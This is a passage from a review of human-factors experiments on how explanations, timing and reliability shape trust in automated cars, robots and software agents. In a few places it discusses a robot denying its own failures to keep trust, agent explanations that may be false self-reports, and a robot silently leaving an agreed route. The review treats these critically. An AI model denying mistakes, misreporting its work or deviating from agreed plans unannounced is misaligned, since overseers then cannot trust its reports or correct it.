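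The paper calls "Car is braking" a "how" message, although it describes what the car is doing rather than how its braking system works. "Obstacle ahead" gives the reason for braking.

Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so least often, 1.06 times. Among students who weren't told the action, hearing the reason made no difference to this count. A true but incomplete message therefore seems to have been worse than no message. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully even though steering was still their job. The message may also have left them wondering why the car was braking when they should have been watching the road.

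Reasons also made drivers more accepting of the car. Koo and colleagues scored acceptance by asking how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The average score, apparently out of 40, was 24.3 with a reason and 21.4 without one.

The driving result needs to be replicated. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six safety measures, road-edge excursions; the others included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. With six measures, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and the statistic in the paper corresponds to about 0.011. The finding also concerns shared control. A passenger in a driverless car isn't steering, so a message that makes her feel less responsible can't cause her to drift out of her lane.

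Evidence from robots supports giving reasons for unexpected actions. In *REX* (2024), people rated a robot that ran into problems and repaired them by itself. They trusted it more and were more satisfied when it explained the reasoning behind the problem and the repair than when it only named the type of problem. The robot made a repair in both cases, so the difference came from the content of the explanation.

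### Before or after the action

The students in the Mustang had about a second's notice at most. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested whether a longer warning helps. Their 32 participants sat in a simulated driverless car that never needed them to take over, and each of them took four drives. Every drive included three unexpected but reasonable actions, such as slowing down behind an oversized vehicle. The drives differed in what participants heard:

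- nothing
- an explanation seven seconds before the car acted, such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"
- an explanation within a second after the car had acted, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes"
- an explanation followed by a request for permission, such as "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before it acted. Average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was not significantly higher than on the silent drive, so giving an explanation was not enough by itself. Du and colleagues think timing explains why earlier studies disagreed. Three studies in which the car explained its actions beforehand had found benefits. In a fourth, the explanation came after the car asked the driver to take over, and drivers understood the reasons better but didn't trust the car significantly more.

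In Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, researcher Lionel Robert compares the car to a friend who is running late, whose call on the way protects trust better than an excuse on arrival. An advance explanation is also a prediction the passenger can check. If she hears "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping", she can look for the vehicle and feel the car slow down, which slightly improves the car's record with her. If the explanation comes afterwards, the car's action may already have startled her.

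Timing may not explain the whole difference, however, because Du and colleagues list different events for each kind of drive. The drive with advance explanations had heavy traffic, an oversized vehicle and an approaching police car. The drive with later explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, which was probably more alarming regardless of what the voice said.

Seven seconds is also a lot of warning. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 200 metres in that time, so it would have to detect the obstacle and choose a response from that distance. It can do this for a change of route or a queue of traffic, but not for a child who runs out from behind a van. The car is therefore least able to explain itself in advance in emergencies, when an unexpected action is most frightening. Slower systems, such as a robot choosing a path or a software agent about to delete a file, can usually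 wait seven seconds with little harm.

On the rating scale, participants trusted the car less and thought it less intelligent when it asked permission than when it explained and went ahead. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed these two about equally high. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives. In a high-risk setting, these ratings shouldn't settle whether a system asks. Asking lets a person stop a harmful action, which may be worth having even if the system seems less intelligent.

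### Warning users when a system may fail

Explaining each action doesn't tell a user when the system is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a way of giving pilots this information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an advisory system that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

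Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The display let them adjust their trust as conditions changed, which a single reliability figure can't do.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, however, reports that information about a different advisory system's confidence didn't improve how accurately people used its advice to manage uncrewed vehicles. It also didn't improve their decision speed, trust in the system or workload. Greater transparency about the advice did improve accuracy. The paper suggests that people may depend more on confidence information when they have another task at the same time and less time to check the advice. This could explain McGuirl and Sarter's result, since pilots are busy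 when approaching to land in icy weather.

A confidence display is also only as reliable as the scores it shows, and one showing GPT-5.5's scores from the Princeton tests would often reassure the user about jobs that didn't warrant it.

Users can also learn about a system's limits before they start. Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019 tested this with an automated car that overtook other traffic on a motorway. In the second experiment, with 47 participants, the car malfunctioned for some of them, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. Average trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, then recovered, among those who had received no detailed warning. Others had been told beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and had experienced a malfunction during practice. Their trust barely changed,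 from 5.8 to 5.7.

Learning about the fault didn't significantly lower trust at the start either, which should reassure manufacturers who fear that disclosing faults will put customers off. The evidence is thin, though. Each group had only 11 to 13 people, and the conclusion rests on a significant dip in one group and no significant dip in the other, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups. The informed group had also practised, so the explanation may not account for the whole effect. Still, the warning described a recognisable condition and what the car would do, the information the moonlit driver needed in advance.

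### A robot that leaves the planned route

The medical officer's vehicle left the road because a bridge might have been down. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on a similar situation. The 82 participants, mostly university students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape on a military mission. The robot had to find the fastest safe route to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a fixed time. The participants had to stay close to the robot and count red and blue barrels, which represented possible bombs.

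Participants first watched a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge, and then followed that route in a training mission. In the main mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. Half the participants heard nothing when it turned. The others had heard spoken updates throughout both missions, and at the turn they heard that the robot had found a faster route because the river "had dried up".

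At the riverbed, participants read the outcome on the screen. Some read that they had crossed and reached the destination two minutes early. Others read that the bed hadn't fully dried, quicksand had made crossing impossible and the mission had failed. Kox and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the four combinations of explanation and outcome.

Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity four times during each mission, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kox and colleagues call the average "perceived trustworthiness". Because participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it, this score measures their beliefs about the robot but not whether they would have chosen to depend on it.

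Trust dropped after the unexplained turn and stayed steady after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The gap narrowed to 1.0 just before the outcome and 0.8 after it. The outcome made a larger difference, since people whose mission succeeded ended 1.6 points above those whose mission failed.

The effect of the outcome on trust did not depend significantly on whether the robot had explained its turn. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the effect of a failure, because they reasoned that people who had already lost trust when the robot turned without explanation would react more strongly to the quicksand. The final ratings in the table are estimates that combine the overall average of 4.5 with the two gaps.

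| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explained the detour | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Robot was silent | 4.9 | 3.3 |

On these estimates, a robot that succeeded without explaining itself scored higher than one that explained itself and failed, although the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The size of the outcome effect probably depends on the stakes. Kox and colleagues had based their expectation partly on an earlier experiment in which people preferred an expressive but clumsy robot to a more efficient one. That robot was helping to make an omelette, a task in which mistakes such as dropping an egg have only minor consequences.

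The detour and its outcome affected ratings of ability more than ratings of integrity. The detour hardly changed ratings of benevolence, perhaps because nothing about the robot's behaviour suggested that it was working for somebody else. The spoken updates had no significant effect on participants' reported effort or on how well they counted barrels.

Some loss of trust after the silent turn may have been reasonable. The robot's goal was to reach the drop by the fastest safe route, but participants had also heard that it was crucial to follow the plan strictly because it had been agreed with the helicopter pilot. Such an order calls for reporting any deviation, so a silent turn looked like disobedience as well as a possible malfunction. Kox and colleagues recommend that in practice a robot should either ask before doing something unplanned or have authority to act alone under conditions agreed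 beforehand.

### What the explanation did and didn't achieve

The experiment can't show that the reason protected trust, because the robot that gave the reason also talked throughout the mission. A voice alone might make a robot seem more capable or more like a colleague. Kox and colleagues reply that the updates made no difference during training, when the robot kept to the plan. This is some evidence against a general effect of speech, but participants had nothing to be reassured about during training. A third group that heard only "Moving to location: right turn" would have helped separate the effect of the reason from the effect of speech. *REX* and the braking experiment both suggest that the reason would still have mattered, though neither involved a robot leaving an agreed route.

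More seriously, the explanation was partly wrong in the failed mission, because the river had not dried up completely. Participants heading for quicksand heard the same explanation as those heading for a safe crossing, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly just before the result. The explanation kept trust about a point higher even though it contained no information about whether the detour would work, since the researchers had assigned the outcomes at random.

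Part of that point may have been justified. A robot that turns off the route without explanation could be broken, while one that gives a relevant reason is at least responding to the river. The explanation was evidence that the robot was pursuing its goal, but not that the ground would hold, and the participants couldn't check because they couldn't see the river when the robot turned.

A more useful message would have separated what the robot had observed from what it had assumed. "River looks dry from here; ground not tested" takes no longer to hear than the original. A supervisor who heard it would have known what to ask about, and might have sent the robot to the bridge or had it test the mud first. With a camera image, she could also have checked whether the river looked dry.

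### Errors compared with justified departures

Ideally, an explanation would preserve trust after a justified unexpected action and let it fall after an error. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in the failed mission. The robot was wrong about the riverbed, but the experiment didn't specify what its sensors had detected, so it may have had good evidence when it turned. Participants still rated it lower because of the quicksand, just as people rated the memory-test adviser lower when their own answers turned out wrong.

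Even justified behaviour, such as a car's request that the driver take over, can reduce trust. In the first of the two motorway experiments, which had 31 participants, average trust fell from about 5.5 to 5.3 after such a request and returned to 5.5 later in the drive. Trust fell again after a second request and did not recover as it had before, though the drive ended soon afterwards.

A robot can also explain why it refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused them immediate help. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when it did. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the explanation prevented the drop. This may be because the detour promised to get participants what they wanted sooner, whereas the refusal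 left them without help they had just asked for. The recovery also qualifies Robert's view that explanations after the fact achieve little, since a person who keeps working with a robot has time to see whether its reason made sense.

After an error, the effect of an explanation depends on how much trust the person still has. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) sorts people into high and low trust and estimates how likely they are to move between the two after a failed delivery. Short explanations helped people with high trust keep it but did not restore it in people who had lost it. With a longer explanation, which also described what the robot was doing to fix the problem, people with high trust kept it 74% of the time and people with low trust returned to high trust 10% of the time. That 10% is low, but it was the best result for repairing trust among the messages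 tested.

Denial also kept trust high, because people blamed the failure on something else. A designer who judged messages only by how much trust they preserved might have the robot deny its mistakes. In a high-risk setting this would be dangerous, because the user would keep sending loads with a vehicle that loses them.

A better test would measure how many bad detours people stop and how many good ones they allow. An explanation that raised both numbers would improve calibration even if average trust stayed the same. Kox and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this because participants couldn't refuse the detour. McGuirl and Sarter came closer by counting stalls and reversed decisions.

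### Explanations for software agents

A software agent may make hundreds of decisions before its user looks at the result, whereas a robot's detour is a single decision. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that such agents need less routine conversation with their users and more explanation. They propose three types of explanation. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent cleaning up a company's customer records.

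| Type of explanation | What it covers | When Jang and Sundar would give it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and process | How the agent understood the goal, its plan, its steps and the tools it used | Preferably before the work starts | "Merge duplicate records, then delete the spare copies." |
| Uncertainty | Assumptions, weak sources and likely errors | During or after the work | "Records with the same email address were treated as one customer." |
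| Coordination | How several agents divide the work and settle disagreements | Preferably before the work starts | "A second agent will check the merges, using the same model." |

Explaining how agents coordinate guards against a kind of overtrust that doesn't arise with a single robot. People may assume a result must be right because several agents agreed on it, or because a "specialist" agent produced it. A user who learns that the checking agent uses the same model as the first agent, and so may make the same mistakes, knows to check the result herself.

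Jang and Sundar place uncertainty explanations during or after the work because an agent can't foresee every doubt it will run into. But an explanation given after an irreversible step comes too late to prevent a mistake. If a married couple shares an email address, the agent in the example will merge their two customer records into one, and nobody can separate them once it has deleted the spare copies. After merging the records, the agent should report its assumption that a shared address means a single customer, and wait before deleting anything.

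The proposal is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether the three types of explanation improve anyone's decisions. The explanations could also be false, since all three types are self-reports when the agent writes them.

### The cost in attention

An agent that explained every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. At five seconds per step, a user would need almost 17 minutes to read through 200 steps. Jang and Sundar criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps as it works than a user can review. They also object that the user can only pause the agent or take over its browser, and cannot correct its course while it continues. They suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when.

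The experiments in cars and with the military robot found no significant increase in workload, but their messages were few and short. Du and colleagues' participants heard roughly one message every two minutes, and the robot delivered four in a mission. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied the burden of interruptions directly. Their 41 participants rode in a simulated driverless car while watching the road, doing a task on a phone or watching a video. On some rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On others, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

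Passengers found the selective voice much less intrusive, rating interruption at 2.14 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.71 when the voice announced everything. Trust was almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.95. Passengers also found delayed messages about as useful as immediate ones.

When passengers watched a pedestrian cross the road in front of them, they rated usefulness at 4.71 with an announcement and 2.39 without one. Some said they didn't need to be told what they could see through the windscreen. Others had treated the voice as proof that the car had noticed the pedestrian too, and one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who had trusted automated vehicles less from the start tended to like the selective voice less.

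Trust was therefore not significantly lower when the car gave no explanation, but it was more than a point lower when the military robot gave none. The most likely reason is that a passenger who sees a pedestrian already knows why the car is stopping, whereas nobody following the robot could see the river. If so, designers should prioritize explaining actions whose reasons the user can't see. Most of a software agent's actions are like this, so it is harder to decide which explanations to leave out.

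Spreading explanations out may also make them easier to absorb. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested an in-car assistant on multi-step requests, such as finding an address in an email and planning a charging stop on the way. For some requests, the 45 participants heard and saw the planned steps and interim results as the assistant worked. For others, they waited in silence for one full answer at the end. Regular updates made the assistant seem much faster (an effect size of 1.01) and raised trust moderately (0.38). They also slightly reduced reported effort (−0.26), even though there were more messages. The results held when participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane, though they steered with a mouse and had no traffic to watch.

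In interviews, participants wanted plenty of detail at first and less as the assistant proved reliable, but they wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This would save users' attention, but it is risky in systems that can do serious harm, because explanations would become sparse after a long run of success, when users have also stopped checking. To bring the detail back in time, the system would have to recognise that a request was unusual, which it may fail to do.

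## Experiments that vary reliability and transparency together

People may trust an assistant that gives more detail about risky requests because it explains itself well or because it has worked well so far. Most experiments on explanations can't separate these two causes, because the system performed the same way in every group. Finding out what each contributes requires a factorial design, in which researchers vary reliability and transparency independently and test every combination.

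### Why both factors have to vary

In ordinary use, the effects of reliability and transparency are hard to separate. A manufacturer that tests its vehicles thoroughly may also build better displays, so users' trust could come from the vehicles' reliability or from the displays. A display that lists past failures tells users about failures they would have missed, which changes how reliable the vehicle seems. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, point out that earlier research typically confounded the two.

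Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared displays that revealed more or less about what a squad's robot was doing. A comparison that varies only transparency can show its effect at one level of reliability, but the result might not hold for a robot that fails more often.

Suppose four groups of officers each work with a different version of the delivery vehicle and then rate their trust in it from 0 to 10. The ratings here are invented.

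| | Plain display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable vehicle | 5 | 3 |
| Reliable vehicle | 7 | 9 |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. Reliability adds 2 points with the plain display and 6 with the detailed one, so its main effect is 4. The detailed display lowers trust in the unreliable vehicle by 2 points and raises trust in the reliable one by 2, so the main effect of transparency is zero. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the interaction is

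$$(9 - 3) - (7 - 5) = 4$$

The detailed display therefore widened the gap in trust between the two vehicles by 4 points, helping officers tell the reliable vehicle from the unreliable one. Researchers would have concluded that transparency increases trust if they had tested only the reliable vehicle, and that it reduces trust if they had tested only the unreliable one. If they had tested both but looked only at the main effect, they would have concluded that transparency has no effect.

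"Transparency improves trust" can mean that average trust rises, that trust becomes better calibrated, or that users make better decisions. Better calibration usually shows up as a wider gap between trust in reliable systems and trust in unreliable ones. Better decisions mean accepting more of a system's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones. An explanation can achieve any one of these effects without the others.

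Interactions are hard to detect. With separate groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction, calculated as a difference between differences, is twice that of a main effect, so a study needs four times as many participants to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size. A small experiment that reports no interaction may have had too few participants to detect one.

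### A model of what to tell the operator

Much of the military research on this question uses a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model builds on Endsley's 1995 theory, which defines situation awareness as noticing the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. It describes three levels of information that an agent's display must contain for an operator to have this awareness of the agent. The questions in the table follow *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), and the messages are invented.

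| Level | What the operator wants to know | Message from the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state, goals and proposed actions | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | "Leaving the road for the ford." |
| 2: reasoning and constraints | Why is it doing that? | "Bridge impassable. The ford is the nearest crossing." |
| 3: projected outcomes and their uncertainty | What should happen next? | "Arrival at 14:20. Safe crossing 80% likely." |

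An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between.

They also say that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less. They want operators to have low trust in unreliable agents, moderate trust in fairly reliable ones and high trust in perfect ones, and they expect better decisions to follow. In the factorial design, they predict an interaction between reliability and transparency, not a main effect of transparency.

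The model also distinguishes more kinds of decision than a count of how often people follow the agent. An operator can accept a correct output, reject a correct one (disuse), accept a wrong one (misuse) or reject a wrong one. Chen and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly rejects the agent's wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong plan. For example, an officer might rightly stop the vehicle from crossing a flooded ford but lose the blood anyway by sending it over a collapsed bridge.

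### A squad robot that made mistakes

Two of the model's developers later tested it on a robot that made mistakes. In Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), people looked out for targets while watching a simulated infantry squad and its small ground robot cross a training course. They saw a reliable and an unreliable robot, each with more and with less transparency. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the course, while the unreliable robot sometimes misread a situation and did the wrong thing.

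Robot errors lowered trust whether or not the robot showed its detailed reasoning. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that observers who had seen an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even after it stopped making mistakes. Those ratings slowly recovered, but the observers' confidence in their own assessments of the robot stayed lower for the rest of the trials. They also found the unreliable robot less likable, less intelligent and less safe.

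A user can reasonably become somewhat less sure of her own assessment after a surprise. In Guo and Yang's model of updating, a failure after nine successes widens the range of success rates that she should consider plausible. But four more successes make the range narrower than before the failure, so the model doesn't justify lasting doubt. An operator who no longer knows what to think of a robot may check everything it does, which is safe, but then she gains little from delegating the work.

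More transparency raised trust in the robot's collecting and filtering of information, but not in its other functions. Neither reliability nor transparency significantly changed how well observers detected targets, how hard they felt they were working, or how much they knew about the situation.

According to the Army Research Laboratory, the robot in the squad experiment always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent version added the underlying logic of its decisions. Wright and colleagues showed that this extra reasoning did little to offset errors, but they did not test how much trust a robot would lose by giving no reasons at all. Kox and colleagues did include a silent robot, and one that explained its detour kept about a point more trust. The two results can both be right if the first reason a robot gives accounts for most of the effect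 on trust.

The observers also had nothing at stake, so the experiment measured their opinions of a robot that somebody else was working with. Because everyone saw both versions, the memory of the faulty robot may have affected ratings of the reliable one, which would make the true effect of reliability larger than it appeared.

### Whether transparency makes trust better calibrated

The clearest sign of the interaction that Chen and colleagues predicted comes from Kaltenbach and Dolgov's experiment with a simulated coffee factory. Participants had to keep temperature and pressure within a target range, using controls that carried out their commands either 65% or 95% of the time. They saw either a one-line display of the current process or a longer display that also included a history of earlier processes (Lehman, 2019, *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*).

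Poor reliability lowered trust with the long display but not with the short one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov suggest that people who saw only one line did not grasp how often the system had failed, and that failures had almost no consequences because people could easily correct them. If they are right, the history did what Chen and colleagues want transparency to do, which is to lower trust in a system that deserves less of it. However, the history was a record of past performance, more like an action log than an explanation.

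The result is fragile because it appeared only on the positively worded items of one of two trust questionnaires. The other questionnaire showed no effect of reliability or transparency, which is surprising given that one system failed seven times as often as the other. A user who can fix a failure by repeating a command may not care much about reliability, but would probably care if each failure lost a shipment of blood.

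Lehman tested for the same interaction in a task modelled on military surveillance. The 61 participants used a joystick to hold a drifting marker on target while also deciding whether photographs of terrain contained a tank. An automated aid classified each photograph, and was right 60% of the time for 30 participants and 90% of the time for the other 31. Every participant saw blocks of photographs with no explanation, with one analysis and one reason, and with two of each. One reason given for reporting a tank was that traffic patterns resembled hostile movements.

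Trust averaged 9.5 out of 12 for the reliable aid and 6.9 for the unreliable one. Transparency had no significant effect (p = 0.59), and neither did its interaction with reliability (p = 0.11). At the start, Lehman had told participants how reliable the aid had been in the past, and more than nine in ten remembered the figure. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from what participants were told rather than from what they saw the aid do.

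The participants may not have used the explanations much. They had 15 seconds for each picture while also steering with one hand, and about a quarter couldn't later identify which line of information had never appeared. In Lehman's follow-up analysis of three late blocks, trust fell slightly as transparency increased. But those blocks came at different points in the session, while trust was still changing, so their order could have produced the trend.

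A larger experiment gives a more informative null result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission in a series. An advisory program called the Recommender was right 65% or 90% of the time and explained its advice in medium or high detail. The published statistics imply about 193 participants, or about 48 for each combination of reliability and detail.

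Trust averaged 3.14 with the more reliable program and 2.30 with the less reliable one, a difference of 0.84 points. More detailed explanations made no significant difference. Judging from the figures that Gegoff and colleagues report, they changed average trust by at most about 0.3 points in either direction, much less than reliability did. The results are less conclusive about calibration, because transparency could have widened or narrowed the gap in trust between the two programs by about 0.6 points without a detectable effect.

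Across these experiments, reliability differences of 25 to 30 percentage points clearly changed trust in advisory systems, whereas adding detail to advice usually changed it little. This does not show that reliability matters more than transparency in general. The two have no common unit, so each comparison holds only for the ranges the researchers chose. Gegoff and colleagues changed reliability by 25 percentage points and transparency from medium to high. Had they compared 88% with 90% reliability, and no explanation with a full one, transparency might have had the larger effect.

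### Better decisions without more trust

The explanations in the Recommender experiment were still useful. People with the more detailed version took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision instead of 18.0, decided more accurately, and reported less workload, but they did not report more trust. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that the explanations helped.

People normally reject good advice along with bad when an adviser is unreliable. Detailed explanations removed this extra disuse but did not reduce the misuse, or acceptance of wrong advice, associated with the 90% reliable program. Gegoff and colleagues connect such misuse with reduced monitoring and checking. A complacent user won't read the reasons closely enough to notice the one case in ten that is wrong. Misuse is the more worrying mistake in high-risk settings, because organisations are most likely to delegate dangerous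 work to systems with good records.

In a related experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency did raise average trust along with accuracy, and people decided faster with less effort. Trust may have risen because the experiment compared low transparency with high, a bigger step than from medium to high. The experiment varied the program's stated confidence instead of its reliability, so it can't show whether transparency would also raise trust in an unreliable program.

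Telling people in advance what an aid takes into account can also help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) used a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect aid. Participants who learned from their instructions which features of the situation the aid used followed it more often and performed better. Following an aid more often improves results as long as the aid is usually right and people were following it too little, but the same increase could have done harm with a worse aid.

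*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that more transparency helped people with greater control over their attention use automation more accurately, but did not help people with less. An operator who is tired or under fire may be closer to the second group, even if she scored well on attention control in a quiet laboratory.

Older experiments produced conflicting results about how reliability and transparency combine. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) describes a 1996 target-recognition task in which more transparency produced the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not. A 2008 study found instead that transparency reduced the damage from low reliability. In a 2015 study of a collision-avoidance system, additional spoken messages cancelled the benefit of high reliability,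 apparently because drivers had too much to listen to. The results may differ because some explanations help a user check an output, while others only make it sound better supported.

### Handing over a task and taking it back

In most of these experiments a person made the final decision, but in Lehman's, participants could also press a button to delegate the remaining pictures in a block to the aid. Only 26 of the 61 ever did so. Neither reliability nor transparency significantly changed how often people delegated, and reliability did not affect how soon they did it. Many kept control even with the 90% reliable aid, although some ran out of time on pictures the aid could have handled.

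Trust predicted whether people agreed with the aid's advice (a correlation of 0.60) but did not significantly predict whether they delegated (0.14). Results from advisory systems may therefore not apply to autonomous ones, since people who readily take a system's advice may still refuse to let it act alone. However, so few people delegated that the experiment had little chance of finding what persuades people to do so. The participants were also students spotting tanks, who had less reason to hand over work than an officer with many casualties waiting.

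Taylor and colleagues studied the opposite transfer, in which a car asks its driver to take control. Thirty people rode in a simulator with a small humanoid robot that spoke for the car. The robot gave half of them only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other half was wrong. On the first drive the robot told drivers the event and the reason, and on the second it told them only the event but they could ask for more.

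Reported trust did not differ significantly by reliability (p = 0.17) or by the style of explanation (p = 0.71), though with only 15 people in each reliability group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. But drivers took longer to take over from the inaccurate robot (2.45 seconds) than from the accurate one (1.54 seconds). At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. Taylor and colleagues think the drivers were checking the road before they acted, which is sensible if the robot is often wrong but risky when the danger is real.

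They also found that drivers obeyed the inaccurate robot less often than the accurate one when it gave only the event (p = 0.035), but about equally often when it gave reasons. They infer that explanations stopped drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. Drivers refused only nine of roughly 240 requests in the whole experiment. The drive without automatic reasons also always came second, when drivers had already heard more wrong statements, so that experience could have produced the refusals instead of the missing reasons.

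The refusals were not clearly better decisions either. The car requested help when fog, roadworks or another condition exceeded its abilities, so it still needed a driver even if the accompanying message contained an error. A driver can reasonably distrust the system's information about the road and still be wrong to ignore its request.

Another result suggests that explanations may carry a risk. After taking over from the inaccurate robot, drivers reached speeds about 5 kilometres per hour higher if it had given its reasons. They may have felt surer of a situation that the robot had partly misdescribed. This comparison has the same problem with the order of the drives, and average speeds did not differ significantly.

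### Explanations that made wrong outputs more convincing

A study of an advisory system for hiring provides better evidence that explanations can mislead. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants fitted a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants read a CV and saw an algorithm's score. The score matched a benchmark from an earlier pilot study for three applicants and was 40% too low for the other three.

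Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how features such as work experience, grades and English skills had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong in the same direction. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had greatly lowered the score, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to notice such contradictions and move further away from the wrong scores.

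As predicted, trust was higher after accurate scores, averaging 2.97 on a five-point scale, than after inaccurate ones, at 2.53. Participants' own ratings differed from accurate scores by 15 points on average and from inaccurate ones by 27. They also said the inaccurate scores matched their expectations less closely. Once the analysis accounted for this, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust, so Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that errors reduce trust by violating expectations.

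Violated expectations explained less of what people did, accounting for 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which participants moved further from wrong scores than from right ones. The rest may partly reflect anchoring, in which a number pulls a person's estimate towards it even when they doubt it. Violated expectations are a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't manipulate expectations separately. Participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together after each applicant, so someone annoyed by a score may have marked it down on both.

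The charts did not make participants significantly more surprised by a wrong score, and they had no significant effect on trust. But they kept participants' ratings closer to the wrong scores, by something like four or five points according to the correlations in the paper, while making almost no difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding at 3.04 instead of 2.58.

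This finding came from an exploratory analysis. Hunsicker and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but the accompanying statistic corresponds to about 0.007, which is still reasonably strong evidence. They had also mentioned before collecting data that explanations might convince people without improving their understanding, and they cite several earlier studies in which explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. The effect may differ in size for other kinds of explanation, or for smaller errors that are harder to notice.

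Reported trust did not reflect the harm. Explanations made decisions worse in this experiment and improved them in the Recommender experiment, but they did not raise trust in either.

The difference may come from the tasks. The people using the Recommender had to say whether its information was accurate before accepting or rejecting the advice, so they had to examine its reasons. The people rating applicants could compare the chart with the CV but did not have to. If this explanation is right, an officer would benefit more from a screen that shows the question "Is the bridge down?" beside a camera image than from one that only states that the bridge is down. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied only whether people have to check the AI's information.

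In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against using explanations to win users' trust. They contend that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models often misrepresent what the model computed, and that experts should verify and certify a system's performance instead. The hiring experiment supports their suspicion of such explanations. The Recommender results support it less well, because the explanations there appear to have helped people verify the advice.

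### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, which should help with small samples, but each of the main ones here addresses only part of the question. Lehman cites a 2011 analysis by Hancock and colleagues of trust in robots, which found that performance-related factors had more influence than the robot's other attributes, the user's characteristics or the environment. The correlation between these performance factors and trust was 0.34, and in experiments their average effect was 0.71 standard deviations. An experiment with 15 people per group, like the one in the driving simulator, would miss an effect of that size about half the time.

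As Lehman describes the categories, performance-related factors include both reliability and transparency. The analysis therefore combines the two variables that a factorial experiment is meant to separate. Its figures don't show that reliability matters more than transparency, though people could easily read them that way.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) narrowed 1,305 search results to 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Explanations may increase trust, but the correlation could also arise because people who already like a system find it easier to understand, or because better systems come with better explanations.

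Higher trust was also not necessarily warranted. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide, and their analysis covers both. A chart that led someone to trust a wrong score could therefore count towards the same positive correlation as a warning that helped someone trust a good system.

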